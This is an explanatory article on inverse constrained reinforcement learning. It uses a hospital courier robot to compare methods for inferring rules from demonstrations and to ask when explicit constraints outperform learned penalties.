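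If an ICRL program had been given a map that allowed diagonal moves, it would have marked part of a much shorter path, or diagonal movement itself, as forbidden, because the expert in the grid demonstrations didn't take that path. The recordings don't show whether the expert's limits also apply to the robot. Li and colleagues assume that they apply only to the demonstrator, while ICRL assumes that they apply to the robot too.

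Their assumption is reasonable for a joystick but risky in general, because they count safety restrictions among the limits. They say their simulated tasks represent robots that can move fast but are demonstrated with controls restricted "for safety and reliability". If a demonstrator moved slowly because someone was standing nearby, the same method would teach the robot to speed up.

### When the reward is unknown too

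So far, the program has been given the information that couriers want to save steps. The bound w ≥ d depends on this, because d measures the reward that the courier gave up. If the reward is unknown, we can't tell how much the courier gave up, or whether they gave up anything. A courier who takes the corridor to enjoy the view, for example, gives up nothing. Liu and colleagues note that infinitely many combinations of reward and constraint can explain the same demonstrations, so ICRL programs usually treat the reward as known.

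Methods that learn both the reward and the constraint need some other way to decide how much of the behaviour each explains. Their survey describes 2022 work by Shicheng Liu and Minghui Zhu, who require both the reward and the constraint to be weighted sums of chosen features. Each reward then has a unique best constraint. A 2023 method by Jang and colleagues learns one overall reward, explains as much of it as possible with task features that the researchers pick by hand, and treats the remainder as the constraint.

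The designers' choice of reward features can determine whether a method infers a preference or a rule. If the only feature in the courier's reward is the number of steps, the program can't represent a fondness for corridors or a dislike of sickrooms, so only a constraint can explain the detour. If the designers add "passes a patient's bed" to the features, a negative weight on that feature explains the same trips without any constraint. A method can return a unique answer in both cases, even though the behaviour is the same.

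### Can simplicity settle it?

Armstrong and Mindermann argued that preferring the simplest explanation fails for the related problem of separating what people want from how rationally they pursue it. They describe a person by a reward R and a planner p, which turns the reward into behaviour and includes all the person's biases. The pair fits the person's policy π if p(R) = π.

Their first result is that behaviour alone can't rule out any reward, because for every reward there is a planner that produces the policy π whatever the reward is. A machine that tries to maximise someone's reward using only their behaviour therefore can't guarantee a small loss by being cautious. Whatever it does, its loss would be at least half of the worst possible under some reward that fits the behaviour.

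Arguments of this kind usually lose their force once simpler explanations count for more. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces an explanation, and found that some absurd explanations are very simple. For the courier, they include:

- The courier wants nothing and takes the corridor by rote.
- The courier's only goal is to do exactly what the courier does.
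- The courier hates doing so, and always picks the worst available action.

Each of these needs only a description of the policy and a few extra instructions. Any correct explanation must contain enough information to produce the policy, so none can be much shorter. They also proved that reversing both the reward and the planner barely changes the explanation's length. For example, a description of a courier who wants to save steps and is good at it is about as long as a description of one who wants to waste steps and is equally bad at it.

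Their argument ends with a conjecture that the explanation people would find reasonable is more complex than the absurd ones. Their evidence is that human biases are numerous and oddly specific, that people disagree about what is rational, and that nobody has found a simple procedure for separating goals from biases. This is suggestive, but a complicated explanation could still be the shortest way to produce complicated behaviour, in which case a preference for simplicity might select the reasonable explanation. The result about reversed rewards doesn't depend on the conjecture.

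ICRL avoids much of this by fixing both the reward and the planner. It assumes that the courier wants to save steps and pursues that goal efficiently or with a known amount of noise, which rules out the absurd explanations. Knowing the reward would not be enough without the assumption about the planner. If a planner always takes the corridor, regardless of the reward and the rules, its behaviour is consistent with a hospital that bans nothing, bans the room, or bans every other route. Realistic examples are a courier who acts from habit and one who has never noticed the second door.

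ICRL also measures simplicity differently, by counting bans. "Forbid everything the couriers didn't do" is a short instruction, so a preference for short programs wouldn't exclude it, but it produces a very long list of bans. Counting bans can still mislead, because one ban on a shared passage is a smaller explanation than separate bans on the rooms beyond it. The greedy search went wrong with the lobby in a similar way.

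### What justifies the assumptions?

The main reply to these difficulties is that nobody infers constraints from behaviour alone. Researchers also use a known reward, a model of the expert and a restricted list of possible constraints to distinguish what was forbidden from what was disliked or impossible. Armstrong and Mindermann accept that people must do something similar when they judge each other. They call these additions normative assumptions, because they are beliefs about what people are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational.

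Researchers can build a simulated expert to satisfy the assumptions, but for human couriers they are hypotheses, and the designers can test some of them. To check the noise level, they can record couriers choosing between two ordinary corridors, one 2 steps longer than the other. If couriers take the longer one on about 12% of trips, β = 1 is a good fit. To check the reward, they can copy Scobee and Sastry, who recorded people crossing the same floor with and without an obstacle. If couriers cut through a similar room when it is empty and unlocked, a fixed habit of using corridors is a less likely explanation, but a dislike of being near sick people would still fit.

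Another possible justification is that people share rules but differ in their tastes. The grass-and-rocks method relies on this when it looks for constraints that help explain both groups' journeys. But people also share many dislikes and inabilities. If every courier in the hospital avoids the room, they may all be obeying the same rule, or they may all dislike sickrooms.

In *Learning human preferences*, Armstrong (2020) wrote that the 2017 result doesn't rule out knowing something about what people want. In his optimistic scenario, a few labelled examples of preferences and biases are enough for a program to interpret everything else people have written about them. For the hospital, we might tell the program that one door is closed by a rule and another is only locked, and let it work out the rest from the hospital's documents.

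In his pessimistic scenario, the categories are too entangled for a few labels to separate them. His example of shared machinery is that moral feelings about purity reuse part of the emotion of disgust. Similarly, a courier who has obeyed the rule about patients' rooms for twenty years could come to feel uncomfortable walking into one. The courier would then have both a rule and a dislike, and might keep avoiding the rooms even if the hospital dropped the rule.

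## What further evidence narrows the constraint down?

Recordings of a single task fit many possible constraints, even when the program is given the expert's goal. One of the easiest ways to rule some of them out is to record the same people doing a different task.

Demonstrations of a new task can remove a false ban from the inferred constraint or reveal a missing one. Suppose the hospital's couriers also take laundry from the ward to a store. The route through the basement takes 5 steps, the one through the patient's room 8 and the one along the corridor 11, and the couriers go through the basement. One laundry trip shows that the basement is open, which ten sample deliveries had left in doubt. On trips to the kitchen, the same couriers walk 9 steps around an operating theatre instead of 4 steps through it, which suggests a ban that the sample deliveries gave no reason to suspect.

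Kim and colleagues built their 2023 method on this idea. They assume that the tasks share rules and transition probabilities and differ only in their rewards.

### A game between a constraint and several policies

With a single task, their method is a zero-sum game, in which one player's gain is the other's loss. The policy player tries to earn as much reward as possible within the current constraint. The constraint player looks for the cost function c that makes the policy look worst in comparison with the expert, which means maximising

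J(π, c) − J(expert, c).

It chooses from a class of candidates that the designers supply, and this class must include the true constraint. Each round has two steps:

1. The policy player solves the CMDP under the current cost function, with the limit set to the expert's own cost.
2. The constraint player compares all the policies found so far with the expert, and picks the cost function that separates them most. A small extra term stops it from changing its choice too sharply.

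After the last round, the program keeps the cost function that does best on recordings it held back.

In the courier example, the first round puts a cost on the patient's room, so the next policy takes the corridor.

Kim and colleagues proved that at least one of the cost functions leads to a policy that earns at least as much reward as the expert and has a true cost at most ε̄T above the expert's, where T is the number of steps. The regret, ε̄, is how much better the constraint player would have done per round with the best single cost function, and it shrinks towards zero as the rounds continue.

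The reward guarantee holds because the expert always meets a limit equal to its own cost, so the best policy within that limit earns at least as much reward as the expert. The safety guarantee holds because the true constraint is among the candidates. If the policies kept breaking it more than the expert did, the constraint player would lose heavily by not choosing that constraint.

Neither argument requires the expert to be efficient, whereas Chou and colleagues' inference needs a known limit on how inefficient the expert is. However, the robot is only guaranteed to be about as safe as the expert. If couriers cross the room on one trip in ten, the robot could learn to do the same.

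When there are several tasks, each has its own policy player, and the constraint player must find one cost function for all of them. It can choose only cost functions that keep every recorded expert within a limit of zero. Costs can be negative in this version, so a limit of zero isn't always a total ban. The constraint player can't choose a cost on the basement alone, because that would put the laundry couriers over the limit.

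### Ten journeys through a maze

The researchers first tested the game on single tasks with the simulated Ant. They gave the Ant either a speed limit of 0.75 or a sloping boundary line, and restricted the candidates to constraints of the right form. After ten rounds, the error was 0.006 for the speed limit and zero to three decimal places for the slope. When they added random noise to the expert's movements, the game no longer found the exact constraint, but its policy was as safe as the expert's and got more reward.

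Their version of Chou and colleagues' method had errors of 0.246 and 0.311. It used a policy search instead of the original path sampling, which was impractical for paths of more than 1,000 steps. It also estimated the constraint only once. The game's error on the speed limit was 0.249 after its first round, so the later rounds may explain much of its advantage there.

For the multi-task test, they put the Ant in a maze with walls that it could pass through at a cost. Each of ten tasks had a different goal in the right-hand column. They divided the maze into 100 cells, of which 36 were wall. Every version of the method found all 36, but most also marked open cells as wall:

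| How the program learned | Open cells marked as wall |
|---|---|
| From one task | 15 |
| From ten tasks separately, averaging the scores | 16 |
| From ten tasks separately, taking the highest score | 33 |
| From ten tasks together | 0 |

The false walls learned from one task would have prevented the robot from completing more than half of the ten tasks. Averaging the results of programs trained on separate tasks didn't help, probably because only a few tasks lead through any given cell near the right-hand column. The programs trained on the other tasks have no examples of an expert there, so most of them mark the cell as wall. When one program learns from all ten tasks, a visit by a single expert is strong evidence that a cell is open.

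### How many tasks are enough?

Identifying the constraint exactly would take a very wide variety of tasks. With a limit of zero, the occupancy measures that exactly meet the limit lie on a flat surface that separates permitted policies from forbidden ones. Two points determine a line in two dimensions, and three points determine a plane in three. Here the number of dimensions is the number of state-action pairs, so Kim and colleagues require that many optimal expert policies, none of which is a mixture of the others. The constraint must also reduce the reward each expert can get, because the policy of an unaffected expert doesn't show where the surface lies. A 9-by-9 grid with eight moves per cell has 648 state-action pairs, so it would take 648 such policies.

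They conclude that these policies would determine the cost function up to its scale. This is slightly too strong for a discounted MDP with several states. For any function v of the state, adding v(s) − γE[v(s′)] to the cost changes every policy's total cost by the same amount, so comparing policies cannot reveal the change.

A weaker guarantee needs much less. Suppose that the recorded tasks and the robot's future tasks are random draws from the same distribution. If the number of recorded tasks is large enough, in proportion to

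log(|F|/δ) × T²/ε²,

where |F| is the number of candidate constraints, then with probability at least 1 − δ the method works well on average. The robot's average cost exceeds the experts' by at most (ε̄ + 3ε)T, and its average reward falls short of theirs by at most 2εT. Halving ε takes four times as many tasks, while squaring the number of candidates at most doubles the number of tasks.

An average can hide a serious failure on a rare task. If one errand in a thousand passes the intensive care unit, a robot that breaks a rule on every such errand adds only 0.001 to the average number of violations per errand.

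Kim and colleagues call exact recovery a "red herring" on realistic problems. Exact recovery requires the value of the constraint everywhere, including places the robot has no reason to enter on any task. If the robot never needs the basement, it doesn't matter whether its map shows the basement as open. This is a good argument for a robot whose future work resembles its training. It is weaker if the hospital moves its laboratory, because the robot's new trips no longer come from the training distribution. It also doesn't apply to someone who wants to know the hospital's rules, because a cost function can produce safe behaviour on familiar tasks and still be wrong about most of the building.

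### Safety without a known reward

The game requires a known reward for every task. The method in *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards* (Lindner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) uses no reward information. It assumes that every demonstration is safe and that each cost is a weighted sum of known features, such as speed or the number of beds passed.

Their program calculates the expected total of each feature for each demonstrated policy. It permits any policy whose totals are a weighted average of the demonstrated ones, because if several sets of totals are within a limit of this kind, their weighted average is too. The permitted totals form a convex hull, the smallest shape without dents that contains all the demonstrated points. The faces of the hull become the constraints of a new CMDP, which the program can solve for any reward.

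Suppose one courier crosses the patient's room on 10% of trips and makes 4 night deliveries a month, while another crosses on 20% and makes none. A robot can safely cross on 15% of trips and make 2 night deliveries, which is the average of the two couriers. But we can't assume it is safe to cross on 20% and make 4, even though a courier has done each separately. The hospital might, for example, count 1 point of disturbance for each percentage point of crossings and 5 for each night delivery, and allow at most 30 points. The couriers score 30 and 20, but this robot would score 40. Lindner and colleagues proved that no set larger than the hull is certain to be safe, because for every policy outside the hull, some set of constraints fits the demonstrations and forbids that policy.

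The method is less general because it doesn't consider what the experts gave up. If every courier uses the corridor and the features record each location, the hull contains only the corridor, so the robot can't use the basement. Kim and colleagues object that a robot limited to replaying past behaviour might do very badly on a new task. This objection is strongest when the features are detailed. If the only feature is the number of beds passed, the basement has the same total as the corridor, and the robot may use it. The safety guarantee then holds only if the hospital's rules depend on nothing but the number of beds passed.

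Lindner and colleagues also proved that ordinary IRL can't guarantee safety in this setting, because any reward that makes the courier's 20% mixture optimal also makes it optimal to cross the room every time. The same problem underlies the scalarization fallacy.

Learning one penalty for all tasks doesn't solve the problem, even when the rewards are known. Suppose a routine sample loses 1 point per step and an urgent one loses 3, so a 2-step shortcut saves 2 points for the routine sample and 6 for the urgent one. The 20% mixture is optimal only if the penalty exactly equals the points saved, so no single penalty works for both. Kim and colleagues avoid this problem by scaling the learned cost separately for each task. The problem also doesn't arise if crossing is banned outright, since any penalty above 6 then works for both kinds of sample.

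Lindner and colleagues tested their method on randomly generated grids, where it consistently returned safe policies. Three versions of IRL did not, although one of them knew the true rewards. In a driving test, the program learned from cars turning left and right at a junction and then had to drive a car straight on. The car stayed safe, and with about 200 demonstrations it also earned high rewards. When the permitted set was small, the program sometimes failed to find a policy and stopped the car before the junction. The IRL cars usually avoided crashes, but they did not keep to speed limits and safe distances when these conflicted with the reward.

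### Experts who want different things

The grass-and-rocks method in *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* also starts without known rewards, but it still uses what the travellers gave up. It learns a reward for each group from unlabelled journeys by repeating three steps:

1. Estimate how likely each journey is to have come from each group. If a journey has a probability of 0.3 under one group's reward and 0.1 under the other's, and the groups are equally common, it has a 75% chance of belonging to the first.
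2. Adjust each group's reward to fit the journeys that probably belong to it.
3. Forbid unvisited places if doing so makes the whole set of journeys sufficiently more probable.

If one group avoids a grassy shortcut and the other uses it, the shortcut isn't forbidden. Places that both groups dislike or never visit can still look forbidden. The designers also have to specify the number of groups, but in the 2026 tests, using two groups instead of one made the average journey only about 3% more probable.

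### How sure should the designers be?

After ten sample deliveries, the Bayesian method of Papadimitriou, Anwar and Brown estimates a 62% chance that the basement is closed, but the designers still have to decide whether the robot may use it.

*Confidence Aware Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Subramanian, Liu and colleagues, 2024) presents a method that lets designers choose a confidence level. The program then looks for a constraint that has at least that probability of being at least as strict as the true one. In the courier's case, a constraint that allows the basement has a 62% chance of being too lax, and so a 38% chance of being strict enough. The program must therefore close the basement if the designers want 70% confidence, but can leave it open if they accept 30%.

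Like the variational method, their program uses a Beta distribution to represent its uncertainty about whether a path is allowed. It uses a low quantile of that distribution rather than the average, which is the same for Beta(1, 1) and Beta(50, 50). At 90% confidence, it takes the value that the true score has a 90% chance of exceeding, which is 0.10 for Beta(1, 1) and about 0.44 for Beta(50, 50). It therefore treats a path with little evidence as much more likely to be off limits.

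Designers can also use this to tell when they have too few demonstrations. They set a confidence level and a minimum reward. With little data, the program has to forbid a lot to reach the confidence level, so the robot earns little reward. If the reward is below the minimum, the designers collect more demonstrations and try again. In a test with the simulated Walker at 80% confidence, the reward rose as the number of demonstrations increased from 100 to 200 to 300, and the share of runs with violations eventually fell below 20% in each case.

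However, a low reward may also mean that the true rule is strict or that the policy trained badly, and more recordings would help with neither. At 70% confidence, Subramanian and colleagues found violation rates below 30% for four of the five simulated robots, all but the pendulum. These rates are only indirect evidence that the confidence levels are accurate. A constraint that is slightly too lax could lead to a violation in every run, while one that is far too lax might cause none if using the extra freedom wouldn't increase the robot's reward.

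### Asking people to judge

It is hard to judge from behaviour alone how serious a violation is. In *Bayesian Constraint Inference from User Demonstrations Based on Margin-Respecting Preference Models*, Papadimitriou and Brown (2024) have a person sort demonstrations into groups, such as good, bad and very bad, and estimate how far apart the groups are. The program then infers whether each feature is a constraint and, separately, how large a penalty it carries.

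The probability that a person prefers demonstration i to demonstration j is

exp(βRᵢ − m) / (exp(βRᵢ − m) + exp(βRⱼ)),

where R is the average reward per step, including penalties, and m is the margin between the two groups. With β = 1 and no margin, a 2-point difference in R gives a probability of 0.88. With a margin of 2, the same difference gives only 0.5, and the program has to increase the penalty until the difference is 4 to return to 0.88. A large margin therefore leads to a large penalty.

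In one test, the only constraint was a line that two robots, HalfCheetah and Ant, should not cross. The program's mean squared error in locating the line was 0.07 for HalfCheetah and 0.20 for Ant, compared with 70 and 103 for Gaurav and colleagues' method. The program also took less than an hour instead of about six, because it didn't have to train a new policy for each candidate constraint. But it had 100 labelled examples of bad behaviour for each robot, while the older method had only demonstrations labelled as good, some of which violated the constraint.

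Judgements of recorded trips can help to distinguish a rule from an inability. A supervisor who watches a recording of someone crossing the patient's room can call it bad, but has no reason to condemn a courier for using a door that used to be locked. The supervisor might still be expressing a personal dislike, and the judgements yield a finite penalty rather than a prohibition. Papadimitriou and Brown's method also requires recordings of bad trips, and making these in a hospital would mean disturbing patients.

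### Bad examples that nobody has to act out

Zhang and colleagues' October 2026 method avoids this by generating higher-reward paths in a learned model. They prove that, if the expert earns the most reward the rules permit, a short path must break a rule whenever following it with the best permitted continuation would earn more than the expert does.

The proof requires a perfect expert, an exact model of how the robot moves, and the exact value of every endpoint. In practice, the program estimates the model and the values, so some of its bad examples may not break the rule. The proof also doesn't show which step of a path breaks the rule. The program trains its network to give the path a high cost on average, so the network may also give a high cost to permitted places next to forbidden ones.

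The learned maps were still useful for planning. In the four mazes, robots using them spent 4% to 9% of their time steps in forbidden areas, compared with 14% to 21% for maps from ICSDICE. Robots using the true maps spent up to 6% of their time steps in forbidden areas because their controller cut across corners.

When the researchers specified that the constraint was a limit on a single number, their program estimated the limit from one demonstration using the equations for a constrained optimum. It recovered a quadcopter's limit of 64 exactly and estimated HalfCheetah's as −2.98 instead of −3. Its estimate for Ant was −2.05 instead of −3, probably because that demonstration was further from optimal.

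### Choosing what to observe

Some false bans come from errors in the program's model of the building. Suppose its map lists a stairwell route as 5 steps when it takes 8. Couriers who take the 6-step corridor then seem to be avoiding a shortcut, so the program bans the stairs. More recordings of the corridor won't correct this, but sending the robot up the stairs will.

In their 2024 work on exploration, Yue and colleagues bounded how much such errors affect the inferred costs. One part of the bound comes from errors about where actions lead, and the other from errors about how much better or worse each action is than the expert's choice. The bound is looser when some action is almost, but not exactly, as good as the expert's, because a small error can then reverse the comparison.

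Two strategies use the bound to decide where the robot should explore. The first is designed to reduce the total error as quickly as possible. The second explores only with policies that could still be optimal, and it clearly outperformed the other exploration strategies tested. Both are designed to recover the whole set of costs that fit the expert's behaviour, so even perfect exploration would not show which cost in that set is the true one. Exploration may also take the robot into places that the unknown rule forbids.

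Designers can instead choose which trips to ask the experts to make. Suppose they ask a courier to carry a package between two places where the basement route takes 5 steps and the next best route takes 14. Under the maximum entropy model with β = 1, a courier free to use the basement would pass up the 9-step saving only about once in 8,100 trips. Seeing a courier avoid the basement once on this trip is therefore as strong evidence that it is closed as about 185 corridor trips on the original sample run. If the courier uses the basement, then it is open, provided that couriers obey the rules.

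Qiu, Chiu and Chou (2025), in *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations*, automated this choice for robots that move continuously. They represent the unknown constraint with a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions that gives a best estimate of the boundary and a measure of uncertainty at each point. The program learns from places where a demonstration presses against the boundary, because the expert's path there shows where the boundary is and which way it faces.

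In each round, the program draws several plausible constraints from the distribution and finds the most uncertain point on each one's boundary. It then looks for a start and a goal whose shortest permitted path would probably touch the boundary at that point. If the boundary bulges outwards, it places them on either side of the bulge, so that the expert has to go around. It places them differently for a boundary that curves inwards, and tries both placements because the true shape is unknown. The expert demonstrates the trips, and the program updates its estimate.

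Qiu and colleagues compared this method with choosing starts and goals at random. For a simulated quadcopter avoiding an hourglass-shaped obstacle, the program misclassified 0.8% of 27,000 test points, compared with 5.8% for random choice. For three obstacles in a simpler vehicle's path, its error rate ranged from 0% to 0.4%, compared with 0.9% to 5.1% for random choice. Most of the improvement was near the edges of the obstacles. The method also produced a more accurate map of a physical obstacle for a robot arm, although they didn't report an accuracy figure.

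They assume that the expert minimises a known cost, and that no small change to the path would lower that cost. Well-chosen trips therefore help narrow down where the boundary is, but not why it is there. For example, the designers should check that the basement door is unlocked before asking for the basement trip.

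## Does an explicit constraint do anything a penalty cannot?

Learning a constraint is harder than learning a penalty because the program has to adjust a cost function, a multiplier and a policy together. Hugessen, Wiltzer and Berseth argued in *Simplifying Constraint Inference with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) that the multiplier is unnecessary. Their method uses ordinary IRL to learn a single penalty, and it matched or beat an established ICRL method on standard benchmarks. If a penalty can always replace a constraint, engineers could drop much of the ICRL procedure.

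### Folding the multiplier into the cost

The ICRL game that Kim and colleagues described looks for the cost c and multiplier λ that make the expert look best in comparison with every other policy:

max over c and λ, min over π, of J(expert, r − λc) − J(π, r − λc).

The two unknowns appear only as the product λc. For the courier, a cost of 1 for entering the patient's room with a multiplier of 3 has the same effect as a cost of 3 with no multiplier. Hugessen and colleagues therefore solve the simpler problem

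max over c, min over π, of J(expert, r − c) − J(π, r − c).

This is IRL with part of the reward already given. The two problems have the same optimal value if every positive multiple of a cost the program can represent is also one it can represent. The simpler problem is the original with λ fixed at 1, so its optimal value can't be higher. It can't be lower either, because every product λc is itself a cost the program could have chosen.

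Anwar and colleagues' classifier doesn't meet this condition, because its costs lie between 0 and 1. A penalty of at most 1 can't stop a courier from taking a shortcut that saves 2 steps, so their method needs the multiplier. Hugessen and colleagues use a network whose output has no upper limit. They also add a term that keeps the cost of the expert's steps close to zero.

The theorem is about the value of the game, so it doesn't remove the difficulty with soft constraints. Under the right penalty, a courier who crosses on 20% of trips and one who always crosses still score the same.

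Hugessen and colleagues compared their method with Anwar and colleagues' maximum entropy method on the five simulated robots from Liu and colleagues' benchmark, with five training runs per robot. They summarised the results across robots with four statistics, including the mean and the median. Their full method earned significantly more reward before any violation on all four statistics, and had significantly fewer violations on three. On individual robots, at least one version of their method earned clearly more reward on three of the five, with a similar violation rate, and there was no clear difference on the other two. They also trained the simulated robot HalfCheetah on demonstrations of which 20%, 50% or 80% broke the rule. Both methods kept violations near zero, and their method's advantage in reward was significant only at 20%.

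These results don't show that removing the multiplier caused the improvement, because the two methods also used different learning algorithms. When Hugessen and colleagues ran the older method with their own algorithm, it performed far worse than its published results. Results also varied widely between runs. Hugessen and colleagues conclude that IRL can compete with ICRL, but say they can't claim it is better in all cases.

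*Lane-Following with Simple ICRL*, a blog post on the same method, describes a test with small robot cars. The known reward was for speed, and the program learned a penalty for leaving the right-hand lane. On the larger of two simulated loops, a car trained with this penalty spent nearly twice as much time in the lane as one rewarded only for speed. Cars trained on a hand-designed reward stayed in the lane even more but barely moved, because the lane term outweighed the reward for driving. The learned penalty balanced speed and lane-keeping more usefully. A real car trained this way completed a few laps of a physical track.

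### When the stakes rise

Most of these tests used the learned penalty in the environment where the program had learned it. In 2025, Yue and colleagues studied what happens when a robot uses it in a different environment. They first confirmed that learning a penalty, which they call inverse reward correction, takes fewer samples than ICRL. Their upper bound on the number of samples needed to estimate the set of explanations that fit the expert is larger for ICRL by a factor of about 1/(1 − γ)², which is 100 for a discount factor of 0.9 and 10,000 for 0.99. ICRL needs the extra samples to estimate how much more reward each action would earn than the expert's choice, which it uses to decide what was forbidden. Because these are upper bounds, the true difference could be smaller.

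They justify this drawback with an example of two paths. One has a reward of 2 but passes through a forbidden state, and the other is safe and has a reward of 1. The expert takes the safe path. A penalty of 1.5 on the forbidden state explains this choice, because it lowers the forbidden path's value to 0.5. In the new environment, the forbidden path has a reward of 2.5 and the safe one only 0.5. With the same penalty, the forbidden path is still worth 1, so the robot takes it. A ban on the state would have excluded that path regardless of its reward.

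They also work through the example on a grid of ten cells with γ = 0.7. The goal is worth 10, and the straight route to it crosses a forbidden cell. At the cell where the routes divide, going straight is worth 4.9 and the detour about 2.4. A penalty of 3 on the forbidden cell lowers the straight route to 1.9, so the agent takes the detour. When the goal is worth 20 and moves along the detour sometimes go wrong, the straight route is worth 6.8 after the penalty and the detour about 4.0, so the agent crosses the forbidden cell. Even if moves never went wrong, the penalty would fail once the goal was worth more than about 12, because the gap between the routes grows in proportion to the goal's value while the penalty stays at 3.

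Yue and colleagues then compared the two approaches on four 7-by-7 grids. In the original environments, the agent moved at random 5% of the time and the reward for reaching the goal was 1. In the new ones, the agent moved at random 10% of the time and the reward was 2, 7, 7 or 15, depending on the grid. The penalties took fewer rounds to learn and worked well at first, but in all four new environments they led to policies that entered forbidden cells. With the learned cost functions, violations fell to zero and the reward approached the expert's.

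Raising the goal's reward from 1 to 15 is a severe test. If the designers had only changed the units of reward, they could have multiplied the penalty by 15 as well. But in a test with HalfCheetah, the learned penalty no longer kept the robot out of the forbidden area after the researchers raised all rewards by only 10% and added a little noise to its sensors. This is probably because IRL does little to raise a penalty further once the learner stops breaking the rule, so the penalty ends up only slightly larger than the original environment required.

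### What the guarantee covers

For hard constraints, Yue and colleagues proved that a cost function learned by ICRL will keep the robot away from certain actions in a new environment, provided the cost was estimated without serious error. The guarantee covers only actions that would earn more reward than the expert's choice in both the old and new environments. If crossing a patient's room is a shortcut in both hospitals, the robot will stay out. But if a forbidden operating theatre was not on any shortcut in the old hospital, the couriers' trips gave no evidence about it, and the robot may go through it on a new route.

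Keeping the robot safe is also easier than keeping it useful because, as the researchers point out, blocking everything the expert didn't do would satisfy the safety guarantee. They proved a separate result about reward under much stronger conditions: every permitted state must get a minimum share of visits, the true rule must be the same in both environments, and actions must have similar effects. The possible loss grows with the square of the error in the learned cost and with the difference between the two environments.

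The safety guarantee fails for soft constraints. Suppose the true cost of entering a state is 1 and the limit is 0.8, so the expert never chooses a route that is certain to enter it. A learned cost of 0.85 explains this equally well. In a new environment, the same route enters the state only 90% of the time. Its true expected cost is 0.9, which is over the limit, but its learned cost is 0.765, so the robot takes it. (Discounting changes both the costs and the limit here by the same factor, so it can be left out.)

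A learned soft constraint still has an advantage over a penalty, because changing the reward doesn't change the cost of a route. Yue and colleagues tested this on one of their grids by raising only the value of the goal. The learned penalty kept the agent within the limit when the goal was worth 1, 1.2 or 1.4, but not at 1.6, 1.8 or 2. The learned cost function kept it within the limit at all six values. Both methods can fail if the effects of actions change.

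Before Yue and colleagues published, Hugessen and colleagues had proposed solving the transfer problem by learning the penalty with IRL and then using it as the cost function of a CMDP in the new environment, where the solver finds a new multiplier. In the two-path example, this would forbid anything with a positive penalty and so keep the robot on the safe path. Yue and colleagues tested penalties without converting them into constraints, so their experiments don't refute this proposal. The experiments do show that the robot needs an explicit constraint in a new environment, even if the program learned that constraint as a penalty.

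This conversion works only if the learned penalty is positive in forbidden places and zero elsewhere. Many reward corrections that explain the expert's behavior don't have this form. A bonus of 3 for using the corridor explains the couriers' trips just as well as a penalty of 3 for entering the room, but nobody could tell from the bonus that the room is forbidden. Hugessen and colleagues reduce this problem by discouraging negative costs and keeping the cost of the expert's steps near zero.

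### Would a larger penalty be enough?

A designer could also keep the penalty and make it much larger, since any penalty above a threshold is enough in the systems that Massiani and colleagues studied. But the threshold depends on the rewards, the discount factor and how the system moves, and designers often can't compute it. Very large penalties can also make learning unstable or discourage exploration, so they expect the smallest sufficient penalty to work best in practice.

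*Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (2022) gives a way to choose a penalty from the range of possible rewards. Once the robot enters an unsafe state, it stays there and receives −C at every step. Suppose an unsafe action leads to such a state within H steps. At best, the robot earns the highest reward, r_max, for H steps and then −C forever. If it stays safe, it earns at least the lowest reward, r_min, at every step. Staying safe is always better if

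C > (r_max − r_min)/γᴴ − r_max.

With rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.99, the penalty C must exceed about 0.11 if failure comes within 10 steps, 1.7 if it can take 100 steps, and 151 if it can take 500. If rewards can reach 15, these thresholds are 15 times larger. A designer who knows the range of possible rewards and the longest possible delay before failure can therefore choose one penalty large enough for every case. The method also assumes that the robot never leaves the unsafe state, but a courier robot that crosses a patient's room continues its delivery.

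Scaling up a learned penalty also scales up its errors. Suppose the program has learned a penalty of 3 for the room and, by mistake, 0.05 for the corridor. The original routes through the room, corridor and basement take 4, 6 and 9 steps, so their totals are 7, 6.05 and 9, and the robot takes the corridor. If the designers multiply the penalties by 100 to be safe, the totals become 304, 11 and 9, and the robot takes the basement. Banning every place with a positive penalty would also close the corridor, so with either method the designers need a threshold to separate real prohibitions from noise.

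In *Position*, Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025) argue more generally against using fixed penalties to train neural networks. Designers set the size of the penalty but find out only after training how much violation it allows. In one example, the goal was to remove half of a network's connections, and searching for the right penalty took seven training runs. A method that adjusts the multiplier during training can meet the target in one run.

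Ramirez and colleagues also argue that penalties make rules easier to weaken without anyone noticing. If a hospital raises the limit on crossings from 0 to 5%, anyone who reads the specification can see the change. But lowering a penalty from 3 to 1.9 looks like routine tuning, even though the robot may start crossing on every trip. An explicit limit has this advantage however the program learned the rule, but someone has to write the limit down.

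### Norms that give way

Ramirez and colleagues limit their argument to non-negotiable requirements, and accept that penalties may suit a soft preference better. Some norms can be broken when enough is at stake. Suppose the couriers would cross the patient's room if it saved more than 20 steps, and everyone in the hospital considers this reasonable. A program that has seen only trips where crossing would save 2 steps might learn either a penalty of 3 or a ban on crossing. The table compares both with what the couriers would do.

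| Steps saved by crossing | Couriers | Penalty of 3 | Ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Stay out | Stays out | Stays out |
| 10 | Stay out | Crosses | Stays out |
| 40 | Cross | Crosses | Stays out |

The penalty is too weak when crossing saves 10 steps, and the ban is too strict when it saves 40. A penalty is the right kind of rule here, but the program needs recordings of high-stakes trips to learn how large the penalty should be. Without them, the choice depends on which error would be worse. For laundry, an unnecessary detour wastes some time, while an unnecessary crossing disturbs a patient, so a ban is the more cautious guess. For a blood sample from a patient who is bleeding heavily, the penalty might be safer.

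In Yue and colleagues' tests, crossing the constraint was always wrong, so an agent that accepted the penalty to get a higher reward always counted as failing. Tests using norms with exceptions would be fairer, and some would favour the penalty.

### Which states does the program mark as forbidden?

So far, the forbidden place has been a room or a cell that the robot either enters or doesn't. In *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube*, Qadri, Swamy and colleagues (2025) asked what region a program finds when it learns an explicit constraint for a machine that takes time to stop or turn.

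Suppose a courier pushes a trolley straight towards a patient's bed and must not hit it. The failure set contains only the states in which the trolley is touching the bed. But a trolley that is half a metre away and moving fast will hit the bed whatever the courier does. The backward reachable tube is the set of all states from which failure is unavoidable, including those in the failure set.

The size of the tube depends on the brakes. A trolley moving at speed v that slows by a each second needs v²/(2a) to stop:

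| Speed | Braking at 1 m/s² | Braking at 4 m/s² |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 m/s | 0.02 m | 0.005 m |
| 1 m/s | 0.5 m | 0.125 m |
| 2 m/s | 2 m | 0.5 m |

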